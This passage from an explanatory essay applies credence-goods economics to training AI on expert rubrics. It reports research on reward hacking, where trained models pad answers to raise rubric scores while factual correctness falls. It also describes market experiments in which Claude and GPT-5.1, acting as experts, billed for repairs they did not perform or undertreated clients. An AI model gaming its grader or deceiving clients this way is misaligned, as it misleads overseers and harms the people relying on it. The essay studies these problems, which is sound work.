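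Tax preparation ranks near the top of the index but gets mixed results in the table. A completed return is a digital product that follows written rules, so it scores well on most of the eight dimensions, but none of them measures whether the client needed the service or whether a cheaper one would have done. A grader would mark tidy paperwork for an unnecessary company structure as highly as tidy paperwork for a useful one.

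Computer repair has the opposite problem. The index gives no credit for opening a machine and replacing a part, because it covers only training that can be done in software. A developer could still train a model to diagnose the fault from a description and test results, and the outcome of the repair would be a quick but incomplete check. The low score for hands-on work is therefore a poor measure of the value of a repair shop's diagnoses.

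Some jobs that earlier measures rated low also score high on the index, including nuclear reactor operators and railroad conductors. The theories partly support these scores. Instruments record what an operator does, and a reading outside the safe range quickly reveals a problem. But much of an operator's value lies in handling rare emergencies, which ordinary records barely cover, so a reward based on normal operation would leave out the most important work.

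Simulability is one way the index improves on the five tests. If a developer can construct a case herself, she knows what the client needs before the model starts. This is how researchers who sent computers with loosened memory modules to repair shops could identify every unneeded part. A developer can likewise insert an error into a working program or invent a taxpayer with a known income, then deduct points for unnecessary work as well as for failure. The method works only for faults that someone knows how to plant, so a model may learn little about obscure ones.

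Simulation also works only if the simulated case behaves like a real one. An artificial taxpayer owes what the law requires, and an artificial bug makes a real program fail. But an artificial therapy client, usually another language model playing a part, gets better according to its designers' assumptions about what helps. A model trained on such clients would learn to satisfy those assumptions, and nobody could tell from its rewards whether it would help a real person.

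## Can experts' own grading stand in where outcomes cannot be checked?

When outcomes don't show whether professional work was good, a developer can pay experts to grade it, but experts are too slow to grade every answer a model produces in training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used about 20,000 medical questions and had the model write 16 answers to each, so one pass through the questions would produce 320,000 answers. At an hour each, grading them would take one expert 160 years of working full time. Developers therefore have experts write down their standards once, as a rubric or a reference answer, and have another model apply them.

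### From a checklist to a reward

One of the medical questions concerns a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units for a full correction. The reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the problem too fast is risky. The question becomes a reward in five steps:

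1. An expert, or a model working from the reference answer, writes the criteria.
2. Each criterion gets a weight, which is 1 if it is essential, 0.7 if important, 0.3 if optional and 0.9 if it concerns avoiding a common mistake.
3. The model in training writes its 16 answers, and a second model, the grader, decides which criteria each answer meets.
4. The weights of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight, give its score.
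5. Training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 units in the first four hours | 1.0 |
| Warns against correcting too fast | 0.9 |
| Explains why to correct only partly at first | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values correctly | 0.7 |
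| Explains what the blood values mean | 0.3 |

An answer that recommends the wrong dose, 400 units, but meets every other criterion scores 4.3 / 5.3 = 0.81. An answer that says only "about 150 units" scores 0.19, although a nurse in a hurry would be better off with it.

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with a simpler reward, in which the grader marks each answer from 1 to 10 without any criteria. In a July 2025 summary, they reported a relative gain from rubrics of up to 28% on HealthBench-1k. HealthBench-1k is a sample of 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by doctors. The current version of the paper reports a gain of up to 31% on HealthBench. Rubrics worked best when the grader saw the whole rubric and gave a single mark, rather than when the weights were added up.

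A smaller experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| Training | Score on HealthBench-1k |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Mark from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by human experts | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

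Either a reference answer or a rubric raised the score by about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer raised it by 12. The experts' rubrics did no better than the best model-written ones. In the main experiment, though, GPT-4o mini both supplied the training reward and scored the final test, so a model that had learned to exploit this grader's mistakes would also have done well on the test.

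### Rewards from a reference answer

When a question has a short correct answer, a developer may not need a rubric. Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, took university exam questions in 48 subjects, including medicine, law and economics, and removed the multiple-choice options. Exact matching would reject correct answers worded differently from the reference answer, so they trained a small model to compare the last line of each answer with the reference. The reward is the model's estimated probability that the answer is correct, so a probability of 80% gives a reward of 0.8.

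| Training | Exam score |
|---|---|
| None | 15.0% |
| Imitating the reference answers | 23.1% |
| Reward for an exact match | 24.2% |
| Trained grader, yes or no | 27.3% |
| Trained grader, degree of confidence | 31.2% |

More data helped only when the grader was good. As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, scores rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the trained grader and fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with exact matching. Replacing the trained grader with an ordinary model of the same size gave a score of 10.9%, lower than with no training.

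All the models were small, and the reference answers in these exams were only about four words long, too short for legal advice. Exam questions also state the problem, while clients pay lawyers partly to identify it.

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) presents JEPO, a method that needs a reference answer but no grader. The model writes out its reasoning, and training favours reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable. The paper reports that JEPO roughly matches ordinary reinforcement learning on questions a program can check, and does better on questions a program can check only partly or not at all. *RLPR* (2025) also uses the model's probability of producing the reference answer as the reward. These methods avoid the expense of grading, but they depend entirely on the reference answer being right.

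### What a rubric leaves out

In the multitask model, a rubric should reduce distortion because it measures more parts of the job than a single check does. The parts it misses tend to concern whether the answer is free of false or misleading claims. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, classified almost 13,000 criteria and found that 90% of the weight went to those that reward an answer for containing something. Only 9% went to criteria that require the grader to check whether a claim is true or that something is absent. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should mention more easily than every way it could mislead.

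Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical rubrics with a strong grader, then had three leading language models compare its answers from before and after training. These judges rated the trained model's answers better on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but rated the original's better on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

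A weak grader also marks criteria as met when they aren't, and this can get worse during training. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained with GPT-4o mini, the grader in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and measured what share of the criteria it newly marked as met were unanimously rejected by the three stronger models. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training, while with the strong grader it stayed between 15% and 21%. A developer can therefore avoid most grading errors by using a stronger grader, but even a stronger grader can't reward something the rubric doesn't mention.

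Even training on the listed criteria can make a model's answers worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training raised a medical model's score on the usual type of rubric from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria, written by doctors and not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

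The paper attributes the problem to adding up points. A reminder to drink water can earn as many points as sending a patient to hospital, and it is much easier to get right. Before any training, the researchers edited answers to see how the reward would change. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

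One remedy is to group the criteria and give credit only if an answer meets every criterion in the group. If the dose, the warning and the reason for a partial correction formed one group in the bicarbonate rubric, the answer with the wrong dose would score 0.51 instead of 0.81. Grouping criteria this way, together with a clause that cancels a group's credit when an answer has a serious failure, raised the score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

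Other researchers have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each training step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, also found that parts of the score can fall while the total rises. They try to infer the criteria missing from the rubric from overall preferences between answers, similar to combining a test score with a head teacher's general impression.

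The evidence of harm comes mostly from medicine. In writing and everyday dialogue, the judges in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* preferred the trained model even without a rubric. Those judges, like the ones Mahmoud and colleagues used, were language models rather than doctors. Even where doctors wrote the criteria, a model scored the answers against them. The studies therefore show that rubric scores can differ from other measures of quality, but not which answers practising doctors would prefer in a blind comparison.

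### How often experts agree

Experts disagree with each other when grading work, and a model's verdict may also differ from theirs. The comparison covering the most occupations is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of work from 44 occupations. Professionals compared finished pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. For law and finance, *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) had pairs of professionals apply rubrics to the same answers. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) did the same with doctors and a Japanese version of HealthBench. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) cites a further figure from MedHELM, another medical benchmark.

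Several of these studies use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Work | Who graded it | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Short exam answers, against a reference (Su and colleagues) | Two language models | Kappa above 0.87 |
| Legal and financial answers, against a rubric (Akyürek and colleagues) | Two professionals | Kappa 0.59 |
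| Medical answers, against a rubric (*JHealthBench-L*) | Two doctors | Kappa 0.51 |
| Medical tasks (MedHELM) | Clinicians | Intraclass correlation 0.43 |
| Finished work from 44 occupations (Patwardhan and colleagues) | Two professionals | 70.8% |

If graders mark half of all criteria as met, a kappa of 0.59 means they agree on about 80% of the criteria, and 0.51 means about 76%. The 70.8% agreement in *GDPval* is only about 21 percentage points above the 50% expected if two graders each tossed a coin. The professions can't be ranked from the table, because the tasks and measures differ and *PRBench* pools lawyers with finance professionals.

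Experts may find it easier to agree on standards than on whether an answer meets them. In *PRBench*, independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. But this figure isn't corrected for chance, and accepting a colleague's criterion takes less thought than writing one.

Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a human's. As models improve, each comparison is therefore likely to provide less information. Each comparison also took over an hour, and testing one model required 1,980 of them, about a working year of expert time.

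### What disagreement does to the signal

If each expert independently reaches the right verdict on a criterion with the same probability, and half of all criteria are met, a kappa of 0.59 implies that each expert is right 88% of the time. A perfect grader would therefore agree with any one expert on only 88% of criteria. A grader that agreed more often would have to share some of that expert's mistakes.

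These mistakes don't limit what a model can learn. A majority vote of three such experts would be right 96% of the time at three times the price, and a vote of five would be right 99% of the time at five times the price. Even without the extra experts, random errors in a reward mostly slow training down.

In *JHealthBench-L*, the best model grader looks about as good as one doctor. It had a kappa of 0.70 with verdicts that doctors had settled through further review, while individual doctors had only 0.51 with each other. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a colleague's verdict is more likely to be wrong than a settled one. By the same calculation, if doctors' errors are independent, a doctor with a kappa of 0.51 with her colleagues would have about 0.71 with the right verdict, close to the model's 0.70.

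The mistakes that experts share limit how well their grading can stand in for outcomes. If most dentists would fill a doubtful tooth that is better left alone, a panel of dentists will agree strongly and the model will learn to recommend the filling. A larger panel would not correct this, because averaging more grades only removes errors that vary from dentist to dentist.

Experts sometimes disagree without any of them being wrong. Two competent lawyers may disagree about whether a client should settle or go to trial because they weigh the risk differently. Training on the majority vote would teach the model to treat the more common preference as the correct answer.

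### A buyer who cannot judge the expert

An AI laboratory that buys rubrics from doctors or lawyers is in much the same position as the car owner, because it employs few people who could tell a careful rubric from a careless one. The credence goods model suggests three possible problems, although this is an inference from theory, not an observation about real suppliers. A rubric may be too crude to separate good advice from bad (undertreatment). It may contain thirty criteria where ten would do (overtreatment). Or the supplier may bill for three hours of a specialist's time when a language model drafted the criteria in a minute (overcharging).

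The laboratory can train a model on the rubrics and see whether it improves, but it may learn very little about their quality. In the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, a buyer who had paid for experts' rubrics but received the best model-written ones would not have detected the substitution from the training results. The benchmark also consists of expert criteria, so any mistake common to the profession would affect both the training and the test.

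Changing how experts are paid replaces one problem with another. A fixed price per rubric rewards rushed work, and an hourly rate rewards slow work or false timesheets. Liability, the rule that worked best with gaskets and coolers, would require the supplier to replace any rubric that was not good enough. But unlike a driver whose car breaks down again, a laboratory needs another expert to tell it that a rubric has failed.

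Developers can pay for less expert work. For *ClinAlign* (2026), doctors revised model-drafted rubrics for 7,034 medical questions, and the researchers generated rubrics for another 16,872 from a set of general health principles. Revising costs less than writing from scratch, but it is harder to check, because a doctor who returns a draft unchanged may not have read it.

### Checking the experts

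The simplest safeguard is selecting experts carefully. *GDPval* accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. Those accepted had 14 years of experience on average and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. Credentials show only that an expert is able to do good work, but reviewing the work gives some evidence of its quality. Each *GDPval* task went through about five human reviews. For *PRBench*, a second expert reviewed and edited every rubric, and staff inspected a random sample.

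**Planted questions.** A laboratory can test experts by mixing answers it has already graded with confidence into the ones they grade. Suppose ten of every hundred answers are planted, each needing a yes-or-no verdict, and an expert must get at least eight of the ten right. An expert who is right 88% of the time passes in about 90% of cases, and one who guesses passes in about 5%. This adds about a tenth to the cost. But like the undercover audits of garages, it covers only questions whose answers somebody already knows.

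Peer prediction pays experts by comparing their verdicts with each other's, so it works without known answers. One version rewards the rate at which two experts agree on the same question, minus the rate at which their verdicts match on different questions. Two careful experts might agree 80% of the time on the same question and 50% on different ones, and be paid for the 30-point difference. An expert who approves everything earns nothing, because she matches her colleague equally often in both cases.

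Experts can also agree by using the same shortcut, which is a weakness of this method. If half of the answers are long, and two experts approve every long answer and reject every short one, they agree 100% of the time on the same question and 50% of the time on different ones. They then earn more by judging length than they would by grading carefully. The method also doubles the cost of every verdict it covers.

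Suppose a rubric takes an expert two hours at $100 an hour, and she can save nearly all of that time by being careless. If the laboratory audits one rubric in ten and the auditor recognises carelessness half the time, she has a 5% chance of being caught. To keep her honest, losing the contract must then cost her at least $4,000. This requires the work to pay well above her other options, for example by $20 an hour over the next 200 hours. The audits themselves cost about $20 per rubric if the auditor takes as long as the author, so the higher pay may be the larger expense.

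A laboratory could also record experts at work. Like verifiability of treatment, recording would make timesheets harder to falsify but would not make bad judgement easier to detect.

### Will the work ever run out?

Some economists expect the demand for expert data to be permanent. Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *No Last Mile*, model an economy in which people's grading, auditing and rubric-writing build up a stock of AI capability. Part of this stock goes out of date each year as laws, standards and tasks change, so people have to keep replacing it. In the long run, the share of all labour that goes into this work is

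γδ / (γδ + (1 − α)(r + δ))

Here γ measures how strongly the stock raises productivity, δ is the fraction that goes out of date each year, α is capital's share in production and r is the discount rate. With values in the middle of Ansari and colleagues' ranges (γ = 0.05, δ = 0.165, α = 0.365 and r = 0.04), the share is about 6%. Their estimate is 5% to 7%. They assumed the ranges for γ and δ instead of measuring them, and describe their choices as conservative.

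Rubrics can become less useful during training as well as when the world changes. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that late in one training run, all eight answers to a question received full marks in 41.2% of cases. The rubric could no longer distinguish between those answers, so further training on them would need new criteria.

That supports the need for continual renewal, but not the claim that people will always do it. In the model, only human labour can add to the stock. The productivity of that labour doesn't appear in the formula, so the share would remain 6% even if better tools let each expert do ten times as much. The 6% figure would no longer hold if AI systems could write and update the rubrics without people. In the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, model-written rubrics already matched human ones, at least when the model had a reference answer to work from.

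Ansari and colleagues may also have a commercial interest in the conclusion. They refer to "our platform data" on contracts and hourly rates, which suggests a link to a marketplace for this kind of work.

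## What happens when the AI is the expert whose work cannot be checked?

A model trained on experts' work becomes an expert itself. Someone who asks it whether a leaking car needs a new cooler can't judge its answer any better than they could judge a mechanic's. Economists have begun to study this problem by putting language models into the laboratory market for gaskets and coolers.

### People and models in one market

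In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) kept the costs and values of the 2011 experiment and had four experts compete for four clients. Each market lasted one round, so nobody had a reputation to protect. The players were either Americans recruited online or copies of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The table shows total income as a percentage of the maximum the market could produce. With no trade, income is 27% of that maximum, because each client gets 1.6 for staying away.

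| Clients | Experts | Neither rule | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 61% | 65% | 84% |
| People | Claude | 37% | 39% | 84% |
| Claude | Claude | 27% | 27% | 100% |

*(Claude's instructions as an expert were to maximise the expert's earnings.)*

The human markets followed the familiar pattern, in which liability helped and verifiability made little difference. With neither rule, 66% of clients went to an expert, and about 30% of the experts intended to cheat at least one client.

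When Claude was the expert and neither rule applied, it fitted a gasket in every car and billed for a cooler. Between 44% and 50% of clients went to an expert, fewer than when the experts were human. Under liability, 77% or 78% of clients went to an expert, whether human or Claude. But clients received about two thirds of the total income when the experts were human and 38% when Claude was the expert, because Claude charged 8 for every repair.

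When Claude played the client in 320 simulated markets without liability, it never went to an expert, even when the expert's instructions would have led the expert to treat clients honestly.

Erlei also gave Claude the records of 300 human clients, which listed the prices each client saw and the expert they chose. Under verifiability, Claude then charged 4 for a gasket and 8 for a cooler, compared with 4 and 7 without the records. The new prices gave both treatments the same markup, and 67% of clients went to an expert, about as many as in the human market. But Claude still fitted a gasket in every car, although it gained nothing by doing so. The records showed how human experts set prices but not which treatments they provided. A model that learns from such data can copy the prices of an honest expert without learning to provide the right treatment.

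### Showing clients the instructions

A single sentence in the prompt changed Claude's behaviour as an expert. With neither liability nor verifiability, Claude treated clients mostly honestly when told to care only about fairness, or to maximise the combined earnings of expert and client. But under liability, it overcharged 92% of the time when told to maximise combined earnings, since false bills don't reduce the total. When told to care only about fairness, it billed honestly under liability, but under verifiability it still gave half of the clients with major problems the minor treatment.

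In another experiment, human experts could let Claude set their prices and choose their treatments. Most did, and even more did when they could also choose its instructions. A small majority of those chose instructions that took the client's earnings into account. The next table shows the results with neither rule.

| Claude's instructions | Can clients see them? | Clients who went to an expert | Efficiency |
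|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the expert | Yes | 80% | 74% |
| Chosen by the expert | No | 66% | 52% |
| Always to maximise the expert's earnings | Yes | 56% | 52% |
| Always to maximise the expert's earnings | No | 70% | 51% |

Disclosure helped when clients had a better option. The share who picked a model with selfish instructions fell from 53% to 11% once they could see the instructions.

These clients could rely on what they saw because the researcher showed them the real instructions. The experts also didn't know that clients might see their choice, so they had no reason to choose instructions to impress them. A real company could publish generous instructions and use selfish ones, and Erlei expects clients to dismiss such disclosures unless regulators enforce them. Clients also can't tell from the instructions what a model does by default. Claude often cheated even when its prompt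 stated no objective.

### GPT-5.1 over sixteen rounds

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for both clients and experts, first in 600 one-round markets. Under liability, every client went to an expert. With neither rule, clients went only to experts instructed to maximise combined earnings, whose average prices of 2 and 6 just covered their costs.

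Under verifiability, the clients did not behave as the theory predicts. They all accepted prices of 4 and 7, which reward an expert for fitting gaskets in every car, and all refused prices of 5 and 9, which have equal markups. The experts would have cheated them at either pair of prices. A client who always got a gasket would have earned 1 on average at the first pair and nothing at the second, so he would have done best to refuse both.

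The two economists then had the same eight agents play 16 rounds, under verifiability or under neither rule. They didn't test liability over repeated rounds. Prices fell quickly and most clients began to trade, but the experts kept cheating unless their instructions told them to consider the client. This table compares how often the agents and the students in the 2011 experiment gave major problems the minor treatment.

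| Experts | Neither rule | Neither rule, with reputation | Verifiability | Verifiability, with reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 100% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1, own earnings | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, combined earnings | 6% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

A human market contains both honest and dishonest sellers, so a client can gain by looking for a better one. Copies of one model with the same instructions behave almost identically, so the client has little except price to base a choice on. The GPT-5.1 clients mostly chose by price. An expert who had any clients typically served about three of the four, compared with one or two in the human markets. With neither rule, clients who could recognise selfish experts kept coming back even though they earned 0.87 per round, about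 half of what they would have got by staying away.

Erlei and Meub also compare total incomes, but these figures are less reliable. If half the problems are major and none of them is solved, the eight agents together can earn at most 12 per round on average. In one market with selfish experts and no successful treatment of major problems, the agents reportedly earned 15.2, so the clients probably had fewer major problems than intended. Some of the apparent effects of reputation and verifiability on income may therefore be due to chance.

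Both studies are better evidence of what models can do than of how often a real AI adviser would cheat. Diagnosis in these games is free and always correct, a sentence in the prompt sets the model's objective, and each study used only one model. Other models may behave differently, since some newer ones in Malenfant's experiment gave up earnings to protect another agent.

### Skilled experts who decline help

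Human experts may also avoid AI because of what using it suggests about them. In *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (Erlei and Meub, 2024), unskilled experts diagnosed problems correctly 50% of the time and skilled ones 75%, but clients couldn't tell them apart. After ten rounds, the experts could rent an algorithm that raised their accuracy to as much as 90% and added 10 to the client's bill.

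Skilled experts rented the algorithm much less often than unskilled ones. This difference didn't appear when experts could buy the same improvement in their own skill, or when only one round remained, so a reputation was worthless. The explanation is that unskilled experts need the algorithm more, so skilled ones can show their ability by doing without it.

Clients lose little from her refusal in this game. If experts act on their diagnoses, raising accuracy from 75% to 90% is worth an average of 10.2 per client, barely more than the algorithm's price, whereas raising it from 50% to 90% is worth 27.2. The effect on training data could be more serious. If the best doctors or lawyers avoid AI tools to protect their reputations, the records those tools collect will come disproportionately from weaker professionals.

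### A promise to pay for failure

The experimenters enforced liability perfectly, but outside the laboratory somebody has to prove that the work failed. *Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026) examines how this need for proof affects a provider who does professional work with AI and promises to compensate clients if the work fails.

Such a promise must be larger than the client's loss to make up for the failures nobody can prove. But it can't be larger than the provider can afford to pay or a court will enforce. Bauer's condition for a promise that meets all these requirements is

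θ × (1 − ξκ) ≥ 1 / M

Here θ is the chance of proving a failure with an independent checker. κ is the share of failures that come from errors common to many models, and ξ is the chance that the checker has the same blind spot in those cases. M is the largest promise the provider can make, as a multiple of the client's loss.

Suppose a failed piece of legal work would cost the client $100,000, an independent checker could prove 85% of failures, and M is 2. The provider can then promise at most $200,000.

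| Checker | Failures it can prove | Promise needed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 85% | $118,000 |
| Shares half the blind spots, and 60% of failures are common errors | 60% | $168,000 |
| Shares half the blind spots, and all failures are common errors | 43% | $235,000 |

The promise becomes impossible in the last case. Bauer expects markets to move toward this case, because better models lose their random errors faster than their shared ones. A better checker of the same kind would help only a little. Even if it proved every failure outside its blind spots, it would still miss half of the common errors, and the provider would have to promise the full $200,000. A checker with different blind spots would help more. The problem doesn't arise where the check is mechanical, as with a formal proof.

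Liability can also deter cheating without fully compensating the client. A mechanic saves 4 by undertreating a client. If she has to pay him 10, the value of the lost repair, whenever he can prove the failure, cheating is unprofitable if he can prove more than 40% of failures. Liability might therefore still discourage cheating in the last row of the table, where the client would not be fully compensated.

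*Three Ceilings* is an unreviewed working paper. Its author declares that he runs a compliance consultancy and is preparing a book on related work. He chose the parameters to represent plausible cases and didn't estimate them from data on contracts or claims. Researchers can't observe ξ because companies don't disclose which models they use.

The results can be sensitive to these choices. Bauer considers six types of professional work in each of four countries and assumes a ξ of 0.4. He finds that promises remain feasible in 12 of the 24 cases if insurance covers AI errors, and in 4 if insurers exclude them, as some began to do in 2026. The second figure assumes that a provider's own capital is 15% of its insured amount. At 25%, that figure rises to 10.

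### Do models make the same mistakes?

Bauer's evidence that models share errors comes mainly from two 2025 conference papers. He reports that Kim, Garg and colleagues tested more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about 33% expected from random choice. On another set, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

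Bauer uses the 60% as his starting value for κ, which is probably too high. If models without a shared blind spot would agree a third of the time by chance, 60% agreement implies that only about 40% of the errors come from a shared blind spot. Agreement on a wrong answer also doesn't show that one model would fail to notice the mistake when checking the other's work.

The second paper, by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, deals more directly with checking. Bauer reports an average correlation of 0.84, across nine model judges, between the scores a judge gave other models and how similar those models were to the judge. This suggests that judges favour models like themselves, but it doesn't show how many errors they miss.

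Using several judges may not solve the problem. Bauer cites a 2026 study by Pombal and colleagues in which judges favoured their own output even when scoring it against objective rubrics. Combining several judges reduced this bias but didn't remove it. He also cites a study by Kuai and colleagues that found hidden dependencies among 18 models from six families. But Gorecki and Hardt, whom he cites too, found real differences between models, so a judge from another company may still catch some errors that one from the same company would miss.

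### A model graded by a similar model

Developers face the same problem when they use one model to grade another during training. The grader takes the place of the client, and if both models have the same weaknesses, it can't detect the mistakes that result.

Suppose a model diagnoses 1,000 cars and gets 200 wrong. The grader would have made 120 of those mistakes itself, so it approves them, and it catches the other 80. It reports an accuracy of 92% when the true figure is 80%. If training corrects every mistake the grader catches, the reported accuracy rises to 100% and the true accuracy to 88%. The remaining 120 mistakes earn the same reward as correct answers, so more training with the same grader can't remove them.

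A larger penalty also cannot deter a mistake that the grader never notices. The mechanic in the liability example risks being caught whenever she undertreats, so having to pay more if caught makes cheating less attractive. But a model can learn a separate response to each kind of case, and the expected penalty for a mistake that always goes unnoticed is zero, however large the penalty for other mistakes.

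A model grader would score low on Catalini, Hui and Wu's measure of verification cost, which counts the checker's time and experience but not the mistakes she shares with whoever did the work. To find those mistakes, a developer needs a check that doesn't depend on a similar model, such as a mechanical test, a case with a planted fault, or an expert's inspection of a random sample of answers the grader approved. In the example, a mechanic who re-examined 100 of the approved cars after training would find about 12 wrong diagnoses, if he didn't make the same mistakes as the models.
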